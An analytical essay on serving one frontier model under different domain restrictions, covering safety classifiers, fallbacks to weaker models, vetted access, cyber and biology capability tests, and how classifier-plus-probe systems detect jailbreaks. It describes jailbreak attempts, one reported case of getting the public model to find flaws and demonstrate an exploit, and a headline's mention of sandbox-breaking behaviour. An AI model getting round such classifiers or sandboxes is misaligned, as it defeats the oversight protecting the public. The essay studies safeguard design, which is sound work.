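# Different restrictions by domain on a single AI model: classifiers, fallbacks to weaker models and vetted access

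## Why one model is served with several sets of restrictions

Some developers of AI models offer the same model to different groups of people under different restrictions. The public can use it for most things, but not for breaking into computers or engineering viruses. A security team that the developer has vetted can also use it to attack the team's own networks, but not to engineer viruses, while a vetted biology laboratory can use it for the restricted biology but not for hacking. The fullest public record of this practice comes from the US company Anthropic, which offers its most capable model under two names. Claude Fable is open to everyone and Claude Mythos only to organisations that Anthropic has approved, but they are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, similarly gives unrestricted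 use of its models with strong hacking skills only to vetted researchers, governments and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

### What a deployed model consists of

The product a customer uses through an app includes more than a trained network. The network is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, which training adjusts until they turn a prompt into a useful answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long safety report that accompanied the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, explains that the model behind both was trained on web text, public and private datasets, and text from other models. Further training then turned the network into an assistant with the values that Anthropic wants it to have.

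In that later stage a model also learns to refuse some requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, so it applies to everyone who uses them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1, a version for vetted users only, still refused malicious coding requests about as often as earlier models did. Testers who want to see what a model can do without these refusals need a separate "helpful-only" variant that has not had harmlessness training.

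Two more layers are outside the network. *Safety classifiers* are separate, smaller AI systems that judge whether a request or a response falls in a restricted category. Account permissions record which classifiers apply to which customer. A developer can switch a classifier off for one customer and leave it on for everyone else without retraining the model. A *configuration* is the underlying model together with the restrictions that apply to one group of users. Configurations are hard to tell apart when no classifier fires. More than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no intervention, and Anthropic wrote at the launch that Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in those sessions.

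The classifiers exist because much expert work with such a model is *dual use*, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A program that finds a security flaw in a company's login page helps the company fix it, but also helps a thief exploit it. Developers worry about *uplift*, which is help with causing harm that a person couldn't get from other available tools. Repeating a paragraph from a chemistry textbook gives no uplift, because a search engine finds the same paragraph, but working out why somebody's laboratory procedure keeps failing may give a great deal.

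People who want the uplift will try to get past the safeguards, and a prompting method that succeeds is called a *jailbreak*. For example, a user whose plain request for a working attack program is blocked might then get the program with a specially prepared prompt. When a classifier flags a request, the developer can refuse it or use a *fallback*, in which a less capable model answers instead. Classifiers can also flag innocent requests. In June 2026, a writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

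### Why one policy for the whole model fails

To learn whether a flaw in a bank's software matters, the bank's network defender has to know how an intruder would exploit it, and may have to build the exploit and try it. The defender doesn't need help with virology. A vaccine researcher needs detailed help with viruses but not with exploits. A single strict policy would stop both of them from doing their ordinary work, and a single loose one would give every user detailed help with both exploits and viruses.

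Vetting people and then opening the entire model to them does not solve this either. A bank's security team earns approval with evidence about its network defence work, which does not show how the bank would handle questions on dangerous pathogens. The team did not ask for access to biology, so there is no reason to take the extra risk. A single switch can only open both domains or close both, but the defender needs only cybersecurity open and the researcher needs only biology open.

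In June 2026, Anthropic's plans called for lifting different safeguards for different users. Its cybersecurity partners received Mythos with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned to give biomedical researchers access with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place. The name "Mythos" therefore covers more than one configuration, and knowing that an organisation has Mythos is not enough to tell which safeguards have been lifted.

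### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

Anthropic began with a much blunter restriction. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other launch partners, and to more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes this programme. The partners' terms limited them to cybersecurity, so a kind of domain restriction already existed, but it was set by contract rather than applied by a filter.

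Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of dual use, judging that the skills that made the model valuable to defenders could also speed up attacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on catastrophic risk. Anthropic made wider release conditional on better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, which it planned to refine first on a less risky Opus model.

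On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so partners (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 9 June, it released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the existing partners. Fable's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and also *distillation*, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. A further set covered work on building frontier AI systems. Axios pointed out that Anthropic had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. The company admitted that it had tuned the classifiers to be stricter than it would have liked in order to launch sooner.

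After access was suspended in June and later restored, many of the changes loosened those first settings. On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology restrictions on Fable 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the number of blocks fell by about 85%, while virology and toxicology remained blocked. Anthropic later described the 85% more narrowly, as the drop in blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

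Version 5.1 was released on 1 September. Restrictions had become a selling point by then, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) listed the adjusted safety interventions alongside price cuts as answers to customers' concerns. Fable 5.1 users could now search for software vulnerabilities, but not develop exploits for them. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in its coding tool, Claude Code. Part of the expected drop came from the new rule rather than better detection, since requests that counted as violations in August were allowed in September. The same release also split vetted access into its present two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

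With version 5.2, on 9 November, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with 5.1 in early testing across its own products. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks cannot confirm this, because blocks fall both when classifiers allow more harmless requests and when they miss more harmful ones.

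### Other ways to release a dangerous model

Withholding the model altogether, as Anthropic did in April, is the surest way to keep it from attackers for a while. The developer Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, thought this reasonable because the security risks were credible and trusted teams needed time to get ahead of them. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks argued in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that when only 200 organisations have a capability, "it barely moves the needle for the industry". That seems too harsh. By early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and because many organisations run the software that these partners maintain, a repair at the source reaches all of them. But Boehm is right about everyone else's private code and networks, which no partner was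 going to inspect. Withholding also denies the whole model to physicists and accountants because of a danger unrelated to their work. And the protection is temporary, because Anthropic itself expected other developers' models to reach similar skills before long.

A developer can instead release the model with one filter for everyone. Nobody then needs vetting, the developer has only one configuration to test, and there is no approved account for a criminal to steal. But it is hard to set one filter that suits both the public and professional defenders. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser's code engine into working attacks, without the browser's outer defences. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 with its safeguards off succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Since Fable 5 passes flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, the company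 put Fable's performance on cyber tasks at nearly the level of that weaker model. A single filter would therefore either hold the bank's defenders to roughly the 8.8% or, if it were loose enough for them, offer something like the 88.4% to any customer. The average rate of intervention is low, at under 5% of sessions, but it understates the effect on people who work in the restricted fields, because the blocked requests are concentrated among them.

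One option is to apply the same very narrow filter to everyone. Anthropic had long done this in biology, where its classifiers blocked only a small selection of requests related to biological weapons. By June, Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough. Models had become better at real scientific tasks, and it was now also concerned that well-resourced groups might seek help with highly risky research that the narrow filter would let through.

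A developer can also remove a dangerous ability from the model itself, either by leaving texts on the subject out of the training data or by training the finished network to lose what it has learned. A major advantage is that neither jailbreaking the model nor stealing it would then expose the ability. Classifiers protect only the model that the developer itself runs. Anthropic conceded that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

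But dangerous abilities do not always come from a body of knowledge that can be separated out. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Similarly, in a biology test, Mythos 5 had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell in adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. It beat specialised protein models without being explicitly trained for the task. Leaving virology papers out of the training data might not remove such a skill, and training away the general reasoning behind it would ruin the product.

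Version 5.2 offers some evidence that a developer can limit a chosen ability without wider damage. During training, Anthropic limited the model's gains in certain kinds of AI research, such as improving the architecture of language models. Help Net Security, citing the company's account, reported that performance in those areas ended up roughly level with the cheaper Opus 5.5 and that related skills such as coding did not suffer. However, limiting further gains is far from erasing a skill. A limit set in training also applies to every user. Permission can't restore an ability the weights lack, so a developer who wants to offer it to vetted users, such as defenders or vaccine researchers, has to train and maintain a second model.

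Domain-specific restrictions leave a model's full abilities in its weights and control who can use those abilities. They barely affect most other work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The effect is sometimes larger. On one coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, a noticeable loss for programmers who may have had no interest in hacking.

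The method also takes a lot of work, including building the classifiers, vetting applicants and watching for jailbreaks. Starting with the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic required all traffic on models of this class to be retained for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests, though it later made exceptions for some business customers. People who deserve access may wait months for it. When Mythos 5.1 was released, only a set of US organisations had access.

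Another drawback is that a developer able to restrict a single domain can do so in its own interest. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, found the split between a limited and a public version reasonable while security teams prepare, but objected to the restriction on building frontier AI and compared it to Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing programs on Windows. Anthropic's stated reason is that it does not want to speed up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards, though it admits it is uncertain how severe that risk is. Hindering competitors and reducing risk would both lead to the same classifier, so an outsider cannot tell the motive from the restriction alone.

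## Deciding which abilities to restrict, and how strictly

Anthropic publishes many of its test results, so outsiders can check much of the reasoning behind its cybersecurity and biology restrictions, though not its motives. The company first measures what the model can do with its safeguards off. It then compares the model's abilities with those of the weaker model that would answer flagged requests, and with those of models anyone can already use. Next, it estimates how much harm the difference could cause. Finally, it draws a line within the domain, so that the public can still get help with patching a server, for example, but not with breaking into one.

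A model's high score on a task is not enough reason to restrict that task, because if the fallback model does it equally well, sending the request there withholds nothing from an attacker. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, it judged Sonnet significantly less capable than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks and gave it safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

### Building exploits and finding flaws

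In the Firefox test mentioned above, the model starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model found. It gets five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes. It has to work out which crashes are useful and turn one into an exploit that can read and copy a secret. An attempt that only gains control of the processor's registers, a halfway stage, earns half marks. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 often got that far and then stalled, while Mythos 5 usually finished the exploit.

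Anthropic separately tests whether the model can find flaws, using about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects. These are taken from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs unexpected inputs until they crash. The model gets a fully patched copy of the program and no hint about where a flaw might be. Any memory-safety crash earns some credit, and full credit requires taking over what the program does next. Anthropic repeated both tests for the September release, and the results of the two rounds follow.

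| Model | Full Firefox exploits | OSS-Fuzz: any crash | OSS-Fuzz: targets with full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 61.5% | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 70.8% | 76.7% | 12 |
| Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 80.0% | 13 |
| Opus 5 | 52.4% | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.0% | 78.7% | 17 |

Mythos 5's success rate at building Firefox exploits is ten times that of Opus 4.8, but its rate at finding crashes is less than a third higher. Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July, matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but finishes only about half of the Firefox exploits. It earned at least half marks in 87.2% of attempts, close to Mythos 5's 90.0%, so it mostly falls short at the last step of building an exploit.

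Another benchmark, ExploitBench, divides the exploitation of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into 16 stages. All the models Anthropic ran could trigger the flaws, but only those since Opus 4.6 made any progress on the later, harder stages. Mythos 5 completed 78% of the stages on average, Opus 4.8 completed 40%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was available to the public, completed 34%. The 44-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 is a reasonable first measure of what an unrestricted Mythos 5 would have added to an attacker's tools in June.

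The narrow gap in finding flaws is weaker evidence than the wide gap in building exploits, because a test may hide real differences between models once several of them score near the top. In September Anthropic dropped a flaw-finding benchmark called CyberGym for this reason, after Mythos 5 had produced some crash in 99.4% of its tasks and Opus 4.8 in 95.7%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding vulnerabilities, because every benchmark for finding them in source code was saturated. It also saw a huge spike in recorded vulnerabilities across 21 organisations when Mythos Preview came out. That suggests a practical gain, though it's unclear how much of the spike came from the model's skill and how much from the effort that companies suddenly put into searching.

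The version 5.2 figures come from a newer test with 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled rediscovered 81.3%, according to Help Net Security. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more than Mythos 5.1 on the same test. That puts Mythos 5.1, the September model, at about 78%, below the cheaper Opus 5.5. Mediasat also cites a footnote in which Anthropic rates Mythos 5.2 roughly on par with Opus 5.5 at this skill in its other evaluations. But an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. So the two models may be close on typical flaws and further apart on the hardest ones.

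### Estimating the harm

Writing an exploit in a test container is only part of an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how much of a whole attack early versions of Mythos 5 could complete against simulated networks, and Anthropic published the institute's conclusions. Mythos 5 completed the attack on one simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. No model the institute had tested, including Mythos 5, completed the attack on a similar network with basic protections such as antivirus software on every machine. Mythos 5 also failed against a simulated industrial control system, where Mythos Preview had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly secured company networks once it was inside them.

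Anthropic's compliance rules divide cyber risk into two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques, but large operations still depend on people. A Tier 2 model conducts operations entirely by itself and develops new offensive abilities. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 but restricted it anyway, because the company judged the test results strong enough to justify extra precautions. In September it also placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, while noting that the model was getting closer to Tier 2. So Anthropic based the restrictions on a looser judgement about how much help the models give, and whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it, rather than on the formal tiers.

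### The four categories of cyber request

When Fable 5 returned after the June suspension, Anthropic published a policy that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems, attacks on the internet backbone | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, privilege escalation, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Blocked |
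| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, testing encryption protocols | Many requests allowed, a large fraction blocked |
| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, incident response, security training | Allowed, apart from errors |

The first two rows differ less in subject than in how much the activities help attackers compared with defenders. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software, to check whether their own alarms work. Anthropic still bans them because it thinks they help attackers far more, or because the possible damage is so great. High-risk activities are the daily work of security professionals. A penetration tester and a criminal intruder may take identical steps on a network, but the tester has the owner's permission, which a classifier cannot verify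 from the conversation. Anthropic said it would block this category until it had better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. The blocks on low-risk requests are mostly a safety margin, in which Anthropic turns away some harmless-looking requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Fraud, cheating in games and cryptocurrency theft fall outside the policy, though separate classifiers cover some of them.

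Finding flaws can fall into either dual-use category, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. This distinction follows directly from the idea of uplift, but it is awkward to apply because nobody knows before a search whether it will turn up a flaw that only Fable could have found. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic moved to a much easier test. Anyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that companies ship to customers. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while an attacker may have only the binary. Anthropic says it chose this test because of that difference in who benefits, not because of the narrow gap in the scores.

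The scores nevertheless fit the new rule. Everyone could already use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, and it found crashes in about as many cases as Mythos 5.1. If Fable had blocked the same work, an attacker could simply have switched to Opus 5. Exploit building stays blocked, and Mythos 5.1 scores far higher on it than the fallback model. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cyber requests even after Opus 5 came out, which makes sense because Opus 5 can complete half of the Firefox exploits.

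The rule is still rough. Much important software has public source code, which attackers can read as easily as maintainers can. A company that depends on an old program but never had its source code can't use Fable to check it, though Anthropic acknowledges that people may have innocent reasons to examine a binary. And if every other frontier model really does miss some flaws, the summer policy would count finding them as high-uplift and restrict it, but a rule based on the form of the code can't distinguish those flaws from others.

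### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic judges biological and chemical abilities against two thresholds. A model reaches *CB-1* if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches *CB-2* if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons, so that a well-funded team could do the whole job without recruiting one.

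Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities without being certain that it does. On a multiple-choice virology test that includes images, the model scored 0.56, while experts averaged 0.221. On two longer tasks about planning the acquisition of a pathogen, it scored 0.77 and 0.91, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that escape DNA suppliers' screening, but Anthropic has since decided to retire that test because it doubts that the scores track whether the designs would work. These results don't prove that a science graduate could carry out the laboratory work, but Anthropic would need compelling evidence to treat such a capable model as below CB-1. Earlier models had the same status, and models with this status get the long-standing narrow filter against weapons questions.

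The evidence on CB-2 is harder to interpret. The strongest signal came from an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates each worked for 16 hours with an expert in using AI models. As a harmless stand-in for research on new weapons, each team planned how to protect rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the same plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In a chemistry trial, Anthropic also found that seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three who had only the internet.

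However, expert testers found that the model was good at recombining published work but rarely had an original idea. It carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them, and it gave overoptimistic timelines until reviewers pushed back. Five teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test the designs in a laboratory before launch. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

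Each of these exercises is too small to be strong evidence on its own. When Anthropic repeated the rice exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, although the model was if anything a little stronger. The order of the teams probably depends a lot on who is in them. It is more informative that generalists with the model's help came close to specialists in both rounds, and that in September the graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart.

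The November exercises used new tasks, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that nobody knows what number would have crossed the threshold. The complaint is fair because CB-2 is defined in words, not by a score, so a series of modest gains could add up without any one of them being judged to cross it. A fixed score would be hard to set while the tasks keep changing, but Anthropic could at least say before each exercise which result would lead it to conclude that the model had reached CB-2.

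Although Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, it released Fable 5 with classifiers that sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The restriction was this broad because of the worry about new weapons. A filter against known weapons can work from a list of known agents and the steps for making them, but no such list exists for new weapons. Someone developing a new weapon would need help with ordinary expert research, such as predicting whether a modified virus shell will assemble, and gene therapists ask for the same help. Mythos 5.2 has since developed a method that accurately modelled 28 of 34 such shells. A narrower restriction would have required Anthropic to work out which parts of frontier biology are dangerous, and it prioritized an early launch.

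In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz described the resulting range of blocked questions as sometimes comically broad. But he defended it, arguing that the realistic alternative to Fable with broad restrictions was Opus 4.8 for every request, not Mythos for everyone. This is a fair defence of the launch, since a biologist who fell back to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than the week before. The defence became weaker over the summer, because by August Anthropic had found a way to let through most of the harmless elementary questions. This suggests that much of the breadth came from haste.

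Anthropic released Opus 5 in July without biology restrictions as broad as Fable's, even though the two models had similar scores. On the virology test, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while an updated version of the test put Mythos 5 ahead by 0.59 to 0.55. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz asked why Fable needs the broad classifiers if Opus 5 does not. He reports Anthropic's explanation as being that Opus 5 wastes effort checking its own work and over-engineers its solutions. But Anthropic's testers had made the same complaint about over-engineering in Mythos 5 a month earlier. The case for treating the two models so differently is therefore weaker in biology than in exploit building, where the measured gap is large. The question became more important once Opus 5 started answering the biology requests that Fable 5.2 blocks. If Opus 5 is nearly as capable in biology, then either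 Fable's restrictions are broader than they need to be or the fallback model is too capable.

### Distillation

The distillation classifier protects the model from being copied. Anthropic had identified large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in authoritarian countries, and it worried that the copies would lack Claude's safeguards. A question about algebra is harmless, but a large enough collection of good answers helps train a rival model. The developer therefore has to look at what someone is collecting, because a list of dangerous subjects would not catch this kind of copying. When the classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers it, so the copier collects an answer from a weaker model.

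The other restrictions partly depend on the distillation restriction, because someone with a copy of Fable could offer help with exploit building or virology to anyone, and the requests would not pass through Anthropic's classifiers. Restricting distillation also benefits Anthropic's business more obviously than the cyber and biology restrictions do, as does the restriction on building frontier AI. Anthropic's safety argument is plausible, but the company has published no measure of uplift for distillation comparable to the Firefox scores.

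### When rival models catch up

Under the *marginal-uplift argument*, a restriction protects people only where the model offers users something they can't get elsewhere, so it should loosen whenever rival models catch up. Anthropic accepts this conclusion and gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding the flaw that month, before any other tool could, Anthropic would rate the incident as severe. It would rate the same behavior at zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

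Anthropic relied on this argument when it brought Fable 5 back. Somebody had reported getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the report did not reveal an ability unique to Fable 5, but it does not show how often each model would find new flaws in unfamiliar code, which is what an attacker would care about.

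Whether an ability offers uplift depends heavily on which rival models count. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that third-party testing in the spring suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos Preview at finding bugs and writing exploits. If that model belonged in the comparison, exploit building at the level of Mythos Preview would already have offered no uplift in May. But companies and governments were still pressing for access to both models, and Anthropic's policy refers to *widely available* ones. That seems the right choice, because an ordinary criminal still can't get an ability that two companies each restrict to vetted users. Similarly, Opus 5's score of 52.4% on Firefox exploits overstates what the public can get from it, because Opus 5 has its own cyber classifiers.

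The obvious objection is that this argument only ever loosens restrictions. If every developer allows whatever its rivals already allow, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them. Each later release then adds almost no uplift compared with what is already available, while the total help available to attackers keeps growing. A developer's own earlier releases can have the same effect. In July Anthropic let everyone use Opus 5 to find flaws in source code, so allowing the same use of Fable 5.1 in September added little to what the public already had.

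The reply is that restricting something freely available elsewhere mainly hinders defenders. An attacker will switch to another model, but a company that has built its security work around Claude may miss the flaw. Anthropic thinks that if many widely available models can find a vulnerability, it is better for Fable to find and fix it too. I expect most security teams would agree about flaw-finding, because once somebody repairs a flaw and users install the update, nobody can exploit it.

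The reply is much weaker in biology, where there is no update to install against a new pathogen and a vaccine may take months or years. It is also weak for ransomware, since more ransomware doesn't help anyone defend against it. Anthropic's written rules reflect some of this difference. The prohibited cyber category makes no exception for things that other models will do, and the definitions of CB-1 and CB-2 don't mention other models. If a competitor began giving the public detailed help with dangerous pathogens, Anthropic would still have to apply its CB-1 protections to Fable.

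## Detecting restricted requests

To keep the public from using Fable to develop exploits, Anthropic has to recognise requests for exploits among a great many ordinary ones before the model finishes answering. Its cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. First, a *probe* screens all traffic. A probe is a detector that takes little compute and reads the main model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. When the probe flags a conversation, a classifier, which is itself a language model, examines it more closely. Anthropic combines the outputs of the probe and the classifier to decide whether to block the conversation.

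### Training a classifier from written rules

A classifier learns from examples, and it would be hard to collect enough real requests for help with chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used language models to write the examples instead.

The researchers began with a *constitution*, which here means a list of plain-English rules for what the classifier should block and allow. For example, the chemical-weapons version classed purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production as harmful, and explaining school chemistry and describing common medications as harmless. A helpful-only model then wrote requests covering all the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers.

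Next, the researchers varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also gave a model descriptions of existing jailbreak techniques and had it generate new attacks, so that the training data would include attempts to get past the classifier. They added a large pool of harmless requests, then trained the classifier, itself a language model, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

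Sharma and colleagues call the harmless list essential for limiting refusals of innocent requests. Without it, a classifier could learn to treat any mention of chemistry as a warning sign, because most of the chemistry in its training data would come from people trying to make weapons.

A trained classifier produces a score, and the developer must choose the threshold above which to block. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives. For example, on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, the classifiers could raise the rate of wrongful refusals by at most half a percentage point. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

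One classifier checked requests and another checked answers. After every *token* (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, so it could stop an answer partway through. In a test on about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, harmful information appeared before the stop in about 1.2% of cases.

An early version of the classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. A later one raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and still blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Better engineering explains only part of that improvement, because the early version covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, while the later one covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the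 broader rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. Fable's classifiers cover far more than weapons, so their error rate is probably higher.

### Adding the probe

The 2025 system judged requests and answers separately, so it could miss attacks in which the request and the answer each look harmless alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but the new classifier needed 50% more computation.

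To reduce computation, the researchers added a smaller classifier that checked all traffic and passed only about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

They then replaced the small classifier with a probe, which is cheaper still. The main model has to compute its activations anyway in order to answer, and normally it discards them afterwards. The probe takes the activations at each token and calculates

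p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, and *p* is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Training the probe only means finding good values for *w* and *b*. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

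Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may begin with the same words. If training counted every token equally, the probe would learn to score that shared opening at about 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm. This lets the score stay low through a harmless opening and heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless conversation. They also averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word cannot set off the alarm.

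Earlier work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe performs about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. A probe alone would be a weak detector, but probes and classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so they do better together. In the 2026 system, the final score for a suspicious exchange is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

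The following table compares the designs that the researchers tested.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design cut refusals of harmless queries by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The table suggests that the probe contributed little to this reduction. Anthropic's newer build of the old design already refused only 0.073%, and the version with the probe refused slightly more than the two designs before it. The probe's advantages are that it uses little compute and resists attack, since testers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt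 in the final design than in any other.

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks the topic, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak attempt. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier determines whether the content is related to biology, and only then does a second classifier, which uses more computing power, examine it. Every biology student's homework therefore goes on to the second stage. This takes some extra computing but does the student no harm, provided that the second stage can distinguish homework from weapons work.

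For Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic started with a set of exchanges that broke its rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most. It then added attacks from automated attackers over several rounds. It weighted the data towards long tasks the model carries out by itself, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

### What the classifiers check

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including uploaded files, web search results, content from connected services and Claude's memory. If they checked only the user's latest message, a user could avoid them by putting a forbidden request in an attachment.

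People can therefore set off a block with text they did not write. A student who asks for a summary of lecture notes might trigger one because of a single virology handout. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest essay for Cremieux, an anonymous biologist complained that a past interest in biology could plausibly be enough to get every query refused. That may be an exaggeration, but it is easier to believe because the classifiers also check memory. A flagged message also stays in the conversation, so a user who switches back to Fable may set off the same classifier again without asking anything new.

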